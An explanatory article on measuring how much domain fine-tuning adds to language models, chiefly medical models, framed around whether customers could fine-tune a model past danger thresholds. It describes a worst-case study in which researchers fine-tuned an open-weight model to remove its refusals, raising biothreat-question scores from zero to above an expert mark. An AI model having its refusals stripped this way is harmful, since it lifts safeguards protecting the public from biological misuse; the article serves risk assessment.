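# What specialised models in science and security show about how much fine-tuning adds

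## What is domain adaptation, and why does it bear on dangerous capability?

Domain adaptation means training a general language model further on material from one field to improve its performance there. Companies and university groups have adapted models to medicine, biology, chemistry, programming and cybersecurity. Many started from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and train, and published the adapted model's scores. Those scores also matter for safety, because someone who wants help with a weapon or a network intrusion can use the same methods that produce a better medical assistant.

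A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer starts with random weights and runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its factual knowledge. A pretrained model continues text well but answers questions unreliably, so the developer then trains it for a shorter period on example conversations and graded tasks. This second stage, called post-training, produces chat and reasoning models.

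Most of the money goes into pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining a research model with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of text took 6,300 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). Compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of text, so ten times the weights and ten times the text would take about 630,000 GPU-hours. Anyone who adapts an existing model gets the results of its pretraining for free, or for the price of a licence.

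### Three ways to train a model further

Baichuan-M2, a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, is a convenient running example because its developers used all three usual methods. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights that had only been pretrained. Here, "fine-tuning" means any further training of an existing model's weights, though some writers use the term only for training on worked examples.

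Continued pretraining is more of the same next-word prediction, on text from the field. Formally, the training program minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(c_t \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}),$$

where $c_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The Baichuan-M2 Team (2025), in *Baichuan-M2*, collected textbooks, clinical monographs, drug databases, recent treatment guidelines and de-identified patient records. They rewrote the text for clarity and inserted passages of explicit reasoning between the paragraphs. Training on medicine alone tends to damage everything else, so they mixed medical, general and mathematical text in the ratio 2:2:1, and on the non-medical part they penalised the model for drifting away from the original model's predictions. Other teams rely more on volume. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes a 7-billion-weight model whose developers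 used 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers, with 500,000 general documents mixed in.

Continued pretraining changes which facts and terms the model has available, and it can take a lot of compute. *Development and bilingual evaluation of Japanese medical large language model* (2024) reports second-hand that Meditron, a medical adaptation of Meta's Llama 2, took 332 hours on 128 processors, or about 42,500 GPU-hours. Developers disagree about whether continued pretraining is necessary, and several recent medical models were built without it. But *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as the foundation for the later steps, and the Baichuan developers argue that a model short of medical knowledge will hallucinate more if post-training comes first.

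Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it now picks up a particular way of responding as well as any knowledge in the answers. Baichuan-M2's developers gathered more than 4 million candidate examples and kept 2 million, of which only about a fifth were medical. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, generated most of the chains of reasoning, and automatic checkers removed responses that reached the wrong answer.

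The training itself takes little compute. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) lists 213 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion weights and 40 for one with 8 billion. Generating the training examples can take far more. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) built medical models small enough for a phone. They report about 100 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and about 8,000 for generating the data. Including failed runs and side experiments, the project used about 30,000 GPU-hours. The answers in the data came from Baichuan-M3, the much larger successor to Baichuan-M2, so much of what the small models gained was knowledge already in a larger specialist model.

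In reinforcement learning the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts, and no model answers to copy. The model produces a group of $G$ answers to the same question, a checker gives each one a reward $R_i$, and the training program makes the better-than-average answers more likely. In the version that Baichuan used, the signal for answer $i$ is simply

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j .$$

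If every answer in the group fails equally, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. As training goes on, the model can start to succeed on questions it used to fail every time. Vitabile and colleagues built a second round of training around the questions their model still failed on all five attempts after the first. When they used random questions instead, the larger of their two models scored 5 points lower on MedXpertQA, an expert-level medical exam.

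The Baichuan-M2 Team attribute the success of reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding to precise, reliable checks, which medicine mostly lacks. They first trained their model on questions with one definite answer. For open-ended questions, they trained a second model to write a scoring sheet for each case, covering criteria such as diagnostic accuracy, safety and communication. In the last phase, the model questioned simulated patients and received scores along the way. The scoring sheets agreed with those of clinical experts 92.7% of the time on 100 cases, though two criteria counted as agreeing if they addressed the same dimension, a generous standard.

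After the training phase that used questions with definite answers, the model improved clearly on diagnosis and treatment planning, but less on medical knowledge. The developers had expected this, and had deliberately used knowledge-heavy material for supervised fine-tuning and reasoning problems for reinforcement learning. Vitabile and colleagues used about 150 GPU-hours for this stage, and *PCQC* (2026) reports 71 for a medical dialogue model, including the simulated patients and the scoring. Neither figure includes the earlier supervised stage.

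### Adding ability, bringing it out, and removing refusals

A model can score higher after training for three different reasons. It may have gained knowledge or skill that it lacked. It may already have had the ability but failed to show it, because it misread the format, stopped too early or didn't ask for a missing detail. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and prompts or tools can do this too, not just training. Finally, the model may have been refusing to answer until training stopped the refusals.

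In *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google Research and Google DeepMind lean towards elicitation in describing MedGemma, a medical version of the open-weight Gemma 3. They write that knowledge from pretraining "needs to be surfaced as capabilities in the post-training stage". They gave the 27-billion-weight text version post-training only. The smaller version did get continued pretraining on medical images, but they added no further medical text, reasoning that Gemma's original text was already broad and large. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a general model may already have trained on the same articles that a medical team later feeds it.

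The gains in Vitabile and colleagues' small medical models were mixed. On the hard part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI with scoring criteria written by physicians, the larger model's score for awareness of context rose from 25.4 to 50.7 and its completeness from 44.4 to 64.1. Accuracy rose less, from 54.8 to 63.5, and instruction following got worse. Much of this looks like better habits, with the model saying more of what a physician would want said and noticing what the patient left out. But the same model also improved from 16.7% to 30.6% on MedXpertQA, which gives no credit for those habits, so they can't explain all of the gain.

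Removing a model's refusals can make fine-tuning appear to teach it much more than it does. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the experts' mark of roughly 20%. The researchers attributed most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to web browsing. In cybersecurity, where the original model never refused and browsing hardly helped, the gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error.

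Added ability is the difficult case for a company's safety argument. The company can remove refusals from its own copy of the model, give that copy tools and careful prompts, and test it. If a customer's training could do no more than this, the test result would be an upper limit on what any customer could reach. But a customer may have data or a checker that the company never had, and training with these could add ability beyond that limit. Test scores don't clearly separate added ability from ability the model already had. An ability that the company's testers failed to bring out will look new when a customer finds it, and it will be just as dangerous.

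### The question a company has to answer

Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains and serves a private copy without releasing the weights. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. When training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm instructions and illicit advice, and blocks it if it fails too often. These tests check what the model will say, but none measures how good it has become at virology or at breaking into networks. According to the guide as of June 2026, OpenAI had closed the service to new users and was winding it down, but any company that offers a similar service faces the same problem.

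The company has to argue that no customer can fine-tune the model past a danger threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. If the unmodified model falls short of that threshold by some margin, the argument holds only when the most a customer could add is smaller than the margin, so the company needs to estimate how much fine-tuning adds.

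The direct way to measure what fine-tuning adds to dangerous capability is to play the attacker, as Wallace and colleagues did. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the resources to build such a model from scratch. On average, their worst-case version performed below o3, a model OpenAI had already judged to be under the threshold. The test is serious, but it covers only one model, and the researchers say they had little earlier work to draw on. They also published only an outline of the training and withheld the resulting weights, which was sensible but leaves outsiders with little to examine.

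The open record of legitimate specialised models is the natural substitute. It contains many attempts by competent teams who wanted the largest gain they could get, at about the right scale. At a cautious guess of five dollars per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys 200,000 GPU-hours, several times what Meditron took. General models may not always stay ahead, either. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports 65.1 on HealthBench for Baichuan's newer medical model, against 63.3 for GPT-5.2-High, a leading general model of the time. However, Baichuan ran that comparison on its own product, and much of the record is self-reported in this way. A gain in ordinary medicine also may not predict a gain in something dangerous.

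Some of the best-known AI systems in biology can't help us estimate how much fine-tuning adds. Protein and genome models are usually trained from random weights on amino acid sequences, DNA sequences or molecular structures, so there is no original language model to compare them with. Jeong and colleagues could measure the effect of medical training because they compared pairs of models that differed only in that training. A model built from scratch may be very capable, and it may be dangerous, but its scores can't show what a customer would gain by fine-tuning a chatbot. A general language model trained further on protein sequences does count, because it can be compared with the model it started from.

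That leaves general models adapted to medicine, biology, chemistry, programming and cybersecurity. Programming has vast amounts of public code, and a computer can check programs by running tests. Success in cybersecurity exercises is equally clear, but there are far fewer of them (Wallace and colleagues trained on 264). Medicine, biology and chemistry have millions of papers and plenty of exam questions, but checking a treatment plan takes a physician's judgement, and checking a laboratory procedure often takes an experiment.

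## How can the gain from fine-tuning be measured?

The basic method is to test the model before and after fine-tuning and subtract the first score from the second. Let $B$ be the base model's score in percent, $A$ the adapted model's score, and $F$ the score of the strongest general model available at the time. The gain over the base model is $A-B$. The gap to the best general model is $A-F$, which is positive when the adapted model scores higher.

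A hospital choosing software cares about the gap between a specialised model and the frontier, while a company that wants to know what a customer could add to the company's model needs the gain over the base model. The two can have opposite signs. For example, a small medical model can improve by 15 points over its base and still be 20 points behind the frontier.

Points mean different things on easy and hard tests, because a base model that already scores 95 can't gain ten more. It therefore helps to divide the gain by the base model's error rate, which gives the share of remaining errors removed:

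$$\frac{A-B}{100-B}.$$

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores on Labwork Bench, a set of questions about how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the outcome. The general model GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%, and a biology model that OpenAI trained from it scored 63.2%, a gain of 7.4 points. GPT-5.5 missed 44.2% of the marks, so the training removed 7.4/44.2, or about 17%, of the remaining errors. On BixBench, a bioinformatics test, an earlier biology model scored 75.1% against 73.2% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. The gain was 1.9 points, or about 7% of the remaining errors.

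The 1.9-point difference on BixBench may not be a gain over the base model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.4 but doesn't name the base model. If the base was an older model, the gain could be well above 1.9 points, and 1.9 would only be the gap to the best general model. Even that gap is uncertain, since OpenAI claims the lead only "among models with published scores". For Labwork Bench, OpenAI names the base model, but the test data is proprietary, so outsiders can't run another company's model on it to find the gap.

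### Points, errors and odds

A third way to measure the gain is to compare the odds of a right answer before and after fine-tuning. A score of 75% means odds of 75 to 25, or 3. Dividing the adapted model's odds by the base model's gives the factor by which fine-tuning multiplied the odds. The table applies all three measures to OpenAI's figures and to some invented scores.

| Base score → adapted score | Points gained | Remaining errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
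|---|---|---|---|
| 55.8 → 63.2 (Labwork Bench) | 7.4 | 17% | 1.36 |
| 73.2 → 75.1 (BixBench) | 1.9 | 7% | 1.10 |
| 5 → 10 | 5 | 5% | 2.11 |
| 50 → 60 | 10 | 20% | 1.50 |
| 90 → 92.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 1.37 |
| 95 → 97 | 2 | 40% | 1.70 |

OpenAI's two results rank in the same order on every measure, but the invented ones don't. A rise from 50 to 60 is larger than a rise from 90 to 92.5 in points and by odds ratio, but smaller in the share of errors removed. It is larger than a rise from 95 to 97 only in points.

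The share of errors removed is a poor measure of improvement when scores are low. A model that goes from 5% to 10% removes only about 5% of its errors but succeeds twice as often, which matters a great deal to someone who can retry an attack until it works. For example, Vitabile and colleagues' medical model rose from 16.7% to 30.6%, which removed about 17% of its remaining errors, the same share as on Labwork Bench, but multiplied its odds of success by 2.2.

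Error share is probably the most useful of the three measures for comparing a weak base from 2023 with a strong one from 2026. Correcting both scores for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests leaves it unchanged, because the correction scales the gain and the base model's errors by the same factor. Mistakes in the answer key do distort it. If 5% of the questions have a wrong key, a perfect model scores about 95%. A rise from 90% to 92% then removes 40% of the errors that any model could remove, though the formula gives 20%. Close to saturation, bad questions can account for most of the remaining errors, and none of the three measures is then very informative.

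### What a fair comparison requires

Jeong and colleagues developed a careful method for comparing medical models with their bases, and most of it applies to other fields. Their basic rule is that the two models in a pair have the same architecture and number of weights and differ only in the medical training. The developers of three of the nine medical model families they examined had published no comparison with the base, and none of the nine families had been tested for statistically significant differences.

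They also chose prompts separately for each model. For every test they generated ten prompt formats with the same meaning, added a default one, and drew ten sets of three solved examples, which makes 110 combinations. Each model tried all of them on up to 500 validation questions and then took the real test with its best one. (In the version without solved examples, only the format varied.)

Trivial differences in prompt format can change the measured gain from fine-tuning. Clinical Camel is a medical adaptation of Llama 2, and on one exam the prompt formats that worked best for the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". Clinical Camel significantly beat Llama 2 on six of eleven medical knowledge tests when both models used the prompts that suited Clinical Camel, but on none when each model used the prompts that suited it best.

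If the base model gets a poor prompt, an improvement that better wording could have produced looks like an effect of fine-tuning. For questions of misuse, I think trying 110 prompts on the base model is the right choice, because a determined attacker would try many prompts before paying for training. Ordinary users don't try that many, so one could argue that this comparison favours the base model too much.

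Finally, Jeong and colleagues used a bootstrap to guard against luck. From a test with $n$ questions, a program draws $n$ at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the medical model's score minus the other model's. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. An interval wholly above zero counts as a win for the medical model, and one that includes zero counts as a tie.

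By a rough calculation, if two models make their errors independently, a 7.4-point difference between scores near 60% needs about 340 questions to reach significance, and a 1.9-point difference near 74% needs about 4,000. Comparing the models question by question reduces the number needed, because they usually fail on many of the same questions. If their results differ on only a tenth of the questions, about 1,100 are enough for the smaller difference.

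Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with their base models on medical knowledge questions, without solved examples in the prompt. When they chose prompts separately for each model and tested for statistical significance, the medical models won 9.0% of comparisons. When they gave both models the prompt that suited the medical one and counted any higher score as a win, the medical models won 74.2%. The same changes raised the share from 28.0% to 60.0% on questions about clinical notes. Part of the increase comes from dropping the significance tests, since two equally good models will each win about half the time if any difference in score counts as a win. But the one-sided prompts probably explain why 74.2% is well above half.

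The method can also miss a gain. One of the image-based exams had only 25 test questions per subject, so each question was worth 4 points and nearly every comparison ended in a tie. These ties are very weak evidence that training added nothing.

### What distorts published gains

The easiest way to inflate a gain is to compare the new model with one weaker than its real starting point, or with an older, well-known model. A subtler way is to compare a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, with one that doesn't. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on a large set of medical tests and ranked them by average win rate. Baichuan-M2 got 0.552 and Qwen2.5-32B got 0.500, but they point out that only Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general reasoning model of about the same size, got 0.559. Neither comparison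 isolates the effect of the medical training, which would require giving the same base model the same reasoning training without the medical material.

Warner and colleagues compared Baichuan-M2 with the version of Qwen that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions, although its real base is the raw pretrained model. Using the raw model would fit the definition better but could make the gain look larger, because raw models answer unreliably. Clinical Camel and another adaptation of raw Llama 2 gained around 20 points on some hospital-record tests when given no solved examples, and Jeong and colleagues warn that this may be an overestimate for that reason. A customer of a fine-tuning service usually starts from a finished model, so gains over raw models are a poor guide to what the customer could add.

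Unequal effort at test time can have a similar effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what RNA sequences do, but this was for the best of ten submissions. A fair test would also give the base model ten submissions, with the same tools and reasoning time.

Many tests come with a training split, a set of practice questions from the same source. Training on it is legitimate, but teaches the model the exam's style as well as the subject. Developers had trained the Med42 medical models on the training splits of all the medical knowledge tests in the study, so Jeong and colleagues left them out of that comparison. In a separate experiment, they trained both models in each pair on the practice questions, which removes the advantage. An attacker is unlikely to have a practice set that closely matches the real task, so gains that depend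 on one are weaker evidence about misuse.

Contamination is harder to deal with because it often leaves no trace. If the medical text contains test questions, the measured gain is too large. If the base model had already seen them during pretraining, the measured gain may be too small because the starting score was inflated. Private tests like Labwork Bench prevent copying from the web, but a company that writes both the test and the training material can still steer the training towards that kind of question, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

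Scoring programs can also reject correct answers because of their formatting, as Warner and colleagues found early on with their own grader. Small models and medical fine-tunes had this problem most often, though even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph where the prompt asked for a short answer. The team rewrote the grader to accept the answer's letter, its exact text, or both.

This error can hide a gain as well as create a false one. BioMedGPT, another medical adaptation of Llama 2, scored lower than its base model on every clinical-note test when it could write freely, often because it refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. When Jeong and colleagues restricted both models to the answer letters, BioMedGPT did better than the base model on half of the tests.

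Refusals raise the same problem in the biology figures. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, unlike GPT-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. Suppose GPT-5.5 refused 4 in every 100 Labwork Bench questions, scored zero on them, and would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest. Without those refusals it would have scored about 58%, and the gain would fall from 7.4 points to about 5. The refusal rate here is hypothetical, but even a few refusals are enough to change the result noticeably. A careful evaluation would count refusals separately, or remove them from the base model before comparing.

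Finally, developers choose what to publish. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, and then describes the task with the largest improvement. Two equally good models would also split the tasks about evenly, although a large gain on one task can still be real. A team whose fine-tuning achieved nothing has little reason to release the model, so the public record probably overstates the typical gain. This matters less when estimating what a skilled attacker could achieve, because the best results are more relevant than the typical one.

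Most of the public evidence also comes from small models. Jeong and colleagues tested pairs of models with between 7 and 70 billion weights, and almost all public comparisons use open-weight bases, because outsiders can run the model both before and after training. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a rare case where a company names a frontier model as the base and publishes scores for both models. Small models generally have more left to learn, and their developers can train them on answers from a larger model, as Vitabile and colleagues did. The strongest model in the world has no better model to learn from, so it may well gain less from fine-tuning.

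### Measuring the gain in pretraining compute

An older approach tried to put all improvements into one unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model with pretraining compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the technique, and an ordinary model would need an estimated compute $C'$ to reach that score without it, the gain is $C'/C$. A value of 5 for fine-tuning means that it improved the test score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have.

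The gain from fine-tuning can be expressed as how many times more pretraining compute would produce the same improvement. One set of estimates used only published results, including those for Minerva, which Google made by training its PaLM models further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On two difficult tests, the version of Minerva with 8 billion weights beat the ordinary PaLM with 540 billion. Google had pretrained both sizes of PaLM on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about 540/8, or 67, times as much compute, and the gain from fine-tuning was therefore more than 67. On two easier tests, the estimated gain was only about 5.

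Where no such direct comparison existed, the researchers sometimes assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If multiplying compute by $r$ adds $D$ points, then a technique that adds $d$ points has the same effect as multiplying compute by $r^{d/D}$. In one case, 200 times the compute added 20 points, so a technique that added 8 points was equivalent to multiplying compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8. The same assumption gave a factor of 1,700 for Minerva on a hard mathematics test, and the researchers found some of these estimates implausibly high.

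Their estimates for fine-tuning vary widely:

| Training material | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | about 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | about 10% |
| Explanations from larger models (Orca) | about 10 | about 2.5% |
| A model's own coding solutions, checked by running them | over 22 | about 0.04% |
| Human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 130 on some language tests, none on many others | about 0.31% |

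Across all the methods the researchers surveyed, including tools and verifiers, the one-off training usually took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Minerva, the closest of these to domain adaptation, took far more. The figure for Orca is uncertain because it depends on a guess at how much compute had gone into ChatGPT. The coding gain was measured from a base model with no fine-tuning for code, so the researchers expected a smaller gain over a stronger starting point.

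A technique can also seem to be worth a lot of pretraining compute because extra pretraining does little for that particular test. Davidson and colleagues discuss this problem, and the temptation for developers to report the tests on which their method does best. Some estimates were inflated further because they used Google's largest PaLM for comparison, which was weak for its size because it had been trained on too little text. I wouldn't put much weight on any single number. The rough conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2020 to 2023: post-training that used little compute could be worth ten or a hundred times the pretraining compute on some tests.

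Later researchers have mostly used the measure for other questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly ten times the pretraining compute on science and mathematics tests. Other papers look at the effect of scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates techniques that help at any level of compute from those that help mainly at high levels. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function $f(C)$, where the new method needs only $C/f(C)$ compute to match the old method at compute $C$. If $f$ changes with scale, a factor of 67 for a model with 8 billion weights may be badly wrong for a frontier model.

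*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) takes a more direct route and measures fine-tuning at different stages of pretraining. Its measure is the fall in test loss, which is how badly the model predicts unseen text from the field. After $T$ pretraining steps, the fall follows

$$\Delta \ell = aT^b + c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. This tracks how the benefit changes as the base improves, without converting it into compute. But a fall in loss doesn't translate directly into exam marks or successful experiments. The researchers also stopped each fine-tuning run at its best point, so the measured benefit is always positive, and a case where further training did harm would not appear in the curve.

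## How much has fine-tuning added in medicine?

Medicine has a long public record of domain adaptation, and much of the early evidence comes from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exams. Google adapted its PaLM language model into Med-PaLM, and followed it with Med-PaLM 2 in 2023. The second version also had a stronger base model, PaLM 2, so medical training can't account for all of its improvement over the first. Later that year, Nori and colleagues outscored both with GPT-4, using careful prompts and no further training.

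GPT-4's lead doesn't show how much the medical training had added to PaLM, and outsiders couldn't test that because Google didn't release the weights. Models in general have also become better at MedQA. Warner and colleagues found an average score of 78.4% across the models they ran, including some with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Open-weight models and a wider range of tests provide better evidence of how much fine-tuning improves on the base model.

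### Ten medical models and their bases

Many teams have adapted open-weight models by continued pretraining on papers from PubMed, the main public index of biomedical research. Researchers had earlier done the same with small models such as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which got better at tasks such as finding medical terms in patient reports. The practice was routine by the time of Llama and Mistral, and according to Jeong and colleagues, each new open general model soon gets a medical counterpart.

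They compared ten of these medical models with their base models on 22 sets of text questions. Most of the sets test medical knowledge. Eight contain questions about real clinical notes, such as whether a patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the medical model was significantly better or worse than its base, with each model given the prompt that suited it best.

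| Test | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no solved examples in the prompt | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Knowledge, three solved examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no solved examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three solved examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Knowledge, after both models trained on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
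| Clinical notes, after both models trained on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The medical models lost 17 of 30 comparisons on clinical notes (56.7%), won 8 and tied 5. There were only 30 comparisons because most of the note sets were too long to fit three solved examples into the prompt, which left three sets and ten models. Two of those three sets are about abbreviations, so the comparisons covered rather narrow reading tasks. This is a bad result for medical training, but it doesn't show that the models had become worse at medicine in general.

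Many of the losses on knowledge questions came from how the models answered. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, losses in tests without solved examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. Wins and losses were then roughly equal, and more than two thirds of comparisons were ties. This is about what we would expect if the medical training had added almost nothing on average, apart from bad answering habits in some models.

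The averages combine very different results from individual models. BioMistral, adapted from a small Mistral model, was the only one to win more knowledge comparisons than it lost both with and without solved examples. Its base model was fairly weak, and its scores stayed low. BioMedGPT lost 92.3% of its knowledge comparisons when the prompt included three examples. Two medical models that read images did no better than most of the text models, winning 6.3% and tying 75.0% of comparisons without solved examples.

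Extra training on medical text helped slightly when both models in each pair had trained on practice questions before being compared. The medical model won just over half of the knowledge comparisons and never lost significantly, with an average gain of 1.6 points.

On the clinical notes, nearly every pair tied at a high score. Many of the same models had done poorly on these notes before fine-tuning on the practice questions, and some of the practice sets had fewer than 460 examples. Fine-tuning on the task itself worked very well, even for the general models, and earlier training on medical text made almost no difference. Part of the improvement must come from learning the answer format, but a customer who has a few hundred examples of the exact task may gain more from training on them than on a large collection of papers.

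Med42 is a medical adaptation of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, trained on question sets and conversations as well as papers. On eight sets of clinical notes, without solved examples, it beat Llama 2 on six and lost on none. After both models had trained on each task, they tied on all eight. Llama 2 could evidently learn these tasks just as well, so Med42 probably did better at first because it responded to instructions better than raw Llama 2.

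The study has limits that matter for a company worried about misuse. The researchers used only questions with fixed answers, and a medical model might still be better at writing a treatment plan. They trained on the practice questions with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights can give different results. Almost all the medical models had also learned mainly from PubMed. The evidence is strong that more public papers add little to a model like Llama 2 or Llama 3, but much weaker that private data or reinforcement learning against a good checker would add little.

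### Clinical cases and hospital work

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, compared medical models with generalist ones on questions that the medical models were unlikely to have seen in training. They used recent case puzzles, 140 from *JAMA* and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and tasks based on patient records. They had expected the medical models to do better, but most did worse than the generalist models.

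However, several of their comparisons use a different general model from the one the developers adapted. The table shows the general model's score and then the medical model's. The last column lists the model that, according to Jeong and colleagues, the developers actually adapted.

| Medical model | Compared with | *JAMA* cases | NEJM cases | Real base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 65.0 → 66.4 | 74.6 → 74.1 | the same |
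| Med42-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | 45.7 → 52.9 | 43.5 → 56.5 | raw Llama-2-70B |
| Clinical Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B-chat | 45.7 → 49.3 | 43.5 → 38.9 | raw Llama-2-70B |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 57.1 → 17.9 | 64.3 → 30.0 | raw Llama-3-8B |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 52.1 → 27.9 | 46.4 → 37.2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 |

BioMistral shows most clearly how the result can depend on which general model is used for comparison. Its developers made it by adapting version 0.1 of Mistral's chat model. Jeong and colleagues compared it with that version and found that it beat its base more consistently than the other medical models they tested. Dorfner and colleagues compared it with version 0.2, and it did much worse than the general model. The two studies also used different tests and prompts, so the change of version may not explain the whole reversal, but only the comparison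 with version 0.1 measures how much the adaptation added.

OpenBioLLM-8B's fall of 34 to 39 points is also hard to interpret. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through Meta's own post-training and the raw model hadn't, so OpenBioLLM-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct differ in more than medical training. Some of the other medical models hardly answered at all. PMC-Llama, an adaptation of the first Llama, scored 2.3% on the NEJM cases and Meditron-7B scored 4.9%. Both scores are far below what guessing would give on multiple-choice questions, so they can't measure medical knowledge. Dorfner and colleagues had already rearranged the prompt for these two models because their first outputs were incomprehensible.

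OpenBioLLM-70B gives the cleanest comparison. Its medical training made no visible difference on the journal cases but lowered its scores on other tasks. When the models had to recognise that a long patient record didn't contain the answer to a question, Llama 3 scored 91.7 and OpenBioLLM scored 62.9. When they had to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, the exact-match score fell from 19.7 to 7.4. A model can apparently keep its medical knowledge through this kind of training and still get worse at the clerical work that hospitals would want from it.

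Med42, by contrast, scored 13 points higher than Llama-2-70B-chat on the NEJM cases. That is 23% fewer errors, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Both models had been trained to follow instructions, so this lead is harder to attribute to answering habits than Med42's lead over raw Llama 2 on clinical notes. It is the study's best evidence that medical training can add something, although Llama-2-70B-chat isn't Med42's own base model.

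Dorfner and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older skills. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning may do less of this damage than continued pretraining, but say their data can't settle it. Their results don't support the idea very well, because OpenBioLLM-8B, which they count among the models with supervised fine-tuning only, had the largest fall. The models with continued pretraining were also all small, so the effect of the method is mixed up with the effect of size.

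### Newer models do better, perhaps because they think longer

Warner and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2026. They tested six recent medical models and left out older ones, which they considered severely outdated and built on outdated base models. As a result, they tested none of the ten text models that Jeong and colleagues examined.

They also measured success differently. Their win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all the tests with somewhat more weight on the larger ones. A tie counts as half a win, and any lead in score, however small, counts as a full win. The ranking for the 19 tests with checkable answers had 71 entries, so MedGemma's gain of 0.041 at 27 billion weights means beating about three more of the 70 rivals on a typical test. That could correspond to a large improvement in accuracy or, where many models score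 nearly the same, a very small one.

The next table shows the win rates on the checkable tests and the GPU-hours each model needed to complete them. The GPU-hours help explain the gains.

| Medical model | General model | Win rate, general → medical | GPU-hours, general → medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 → 0.378 | 2.8 → 24.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 → 0.502 | 6.3 → 40.3 |
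| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 → 0.552 | 17.4 → 69.2 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.500 → 0.552 | 5.7 → 47.1 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 → 0.598 | 403.0 → 241.2 |

The paper gives two sets of figures for AntAngelMed, a medical model with about 100 billion weights. A summary table lists 0.489 for AntAngelMed and 0.487 for its base, which would mean almost no gain. The full ranking lists 0.552 and 0.517, which match the paper's text. The summary table also differs slightly from the full ranking for several other models, so it may come from an earlier calculation.

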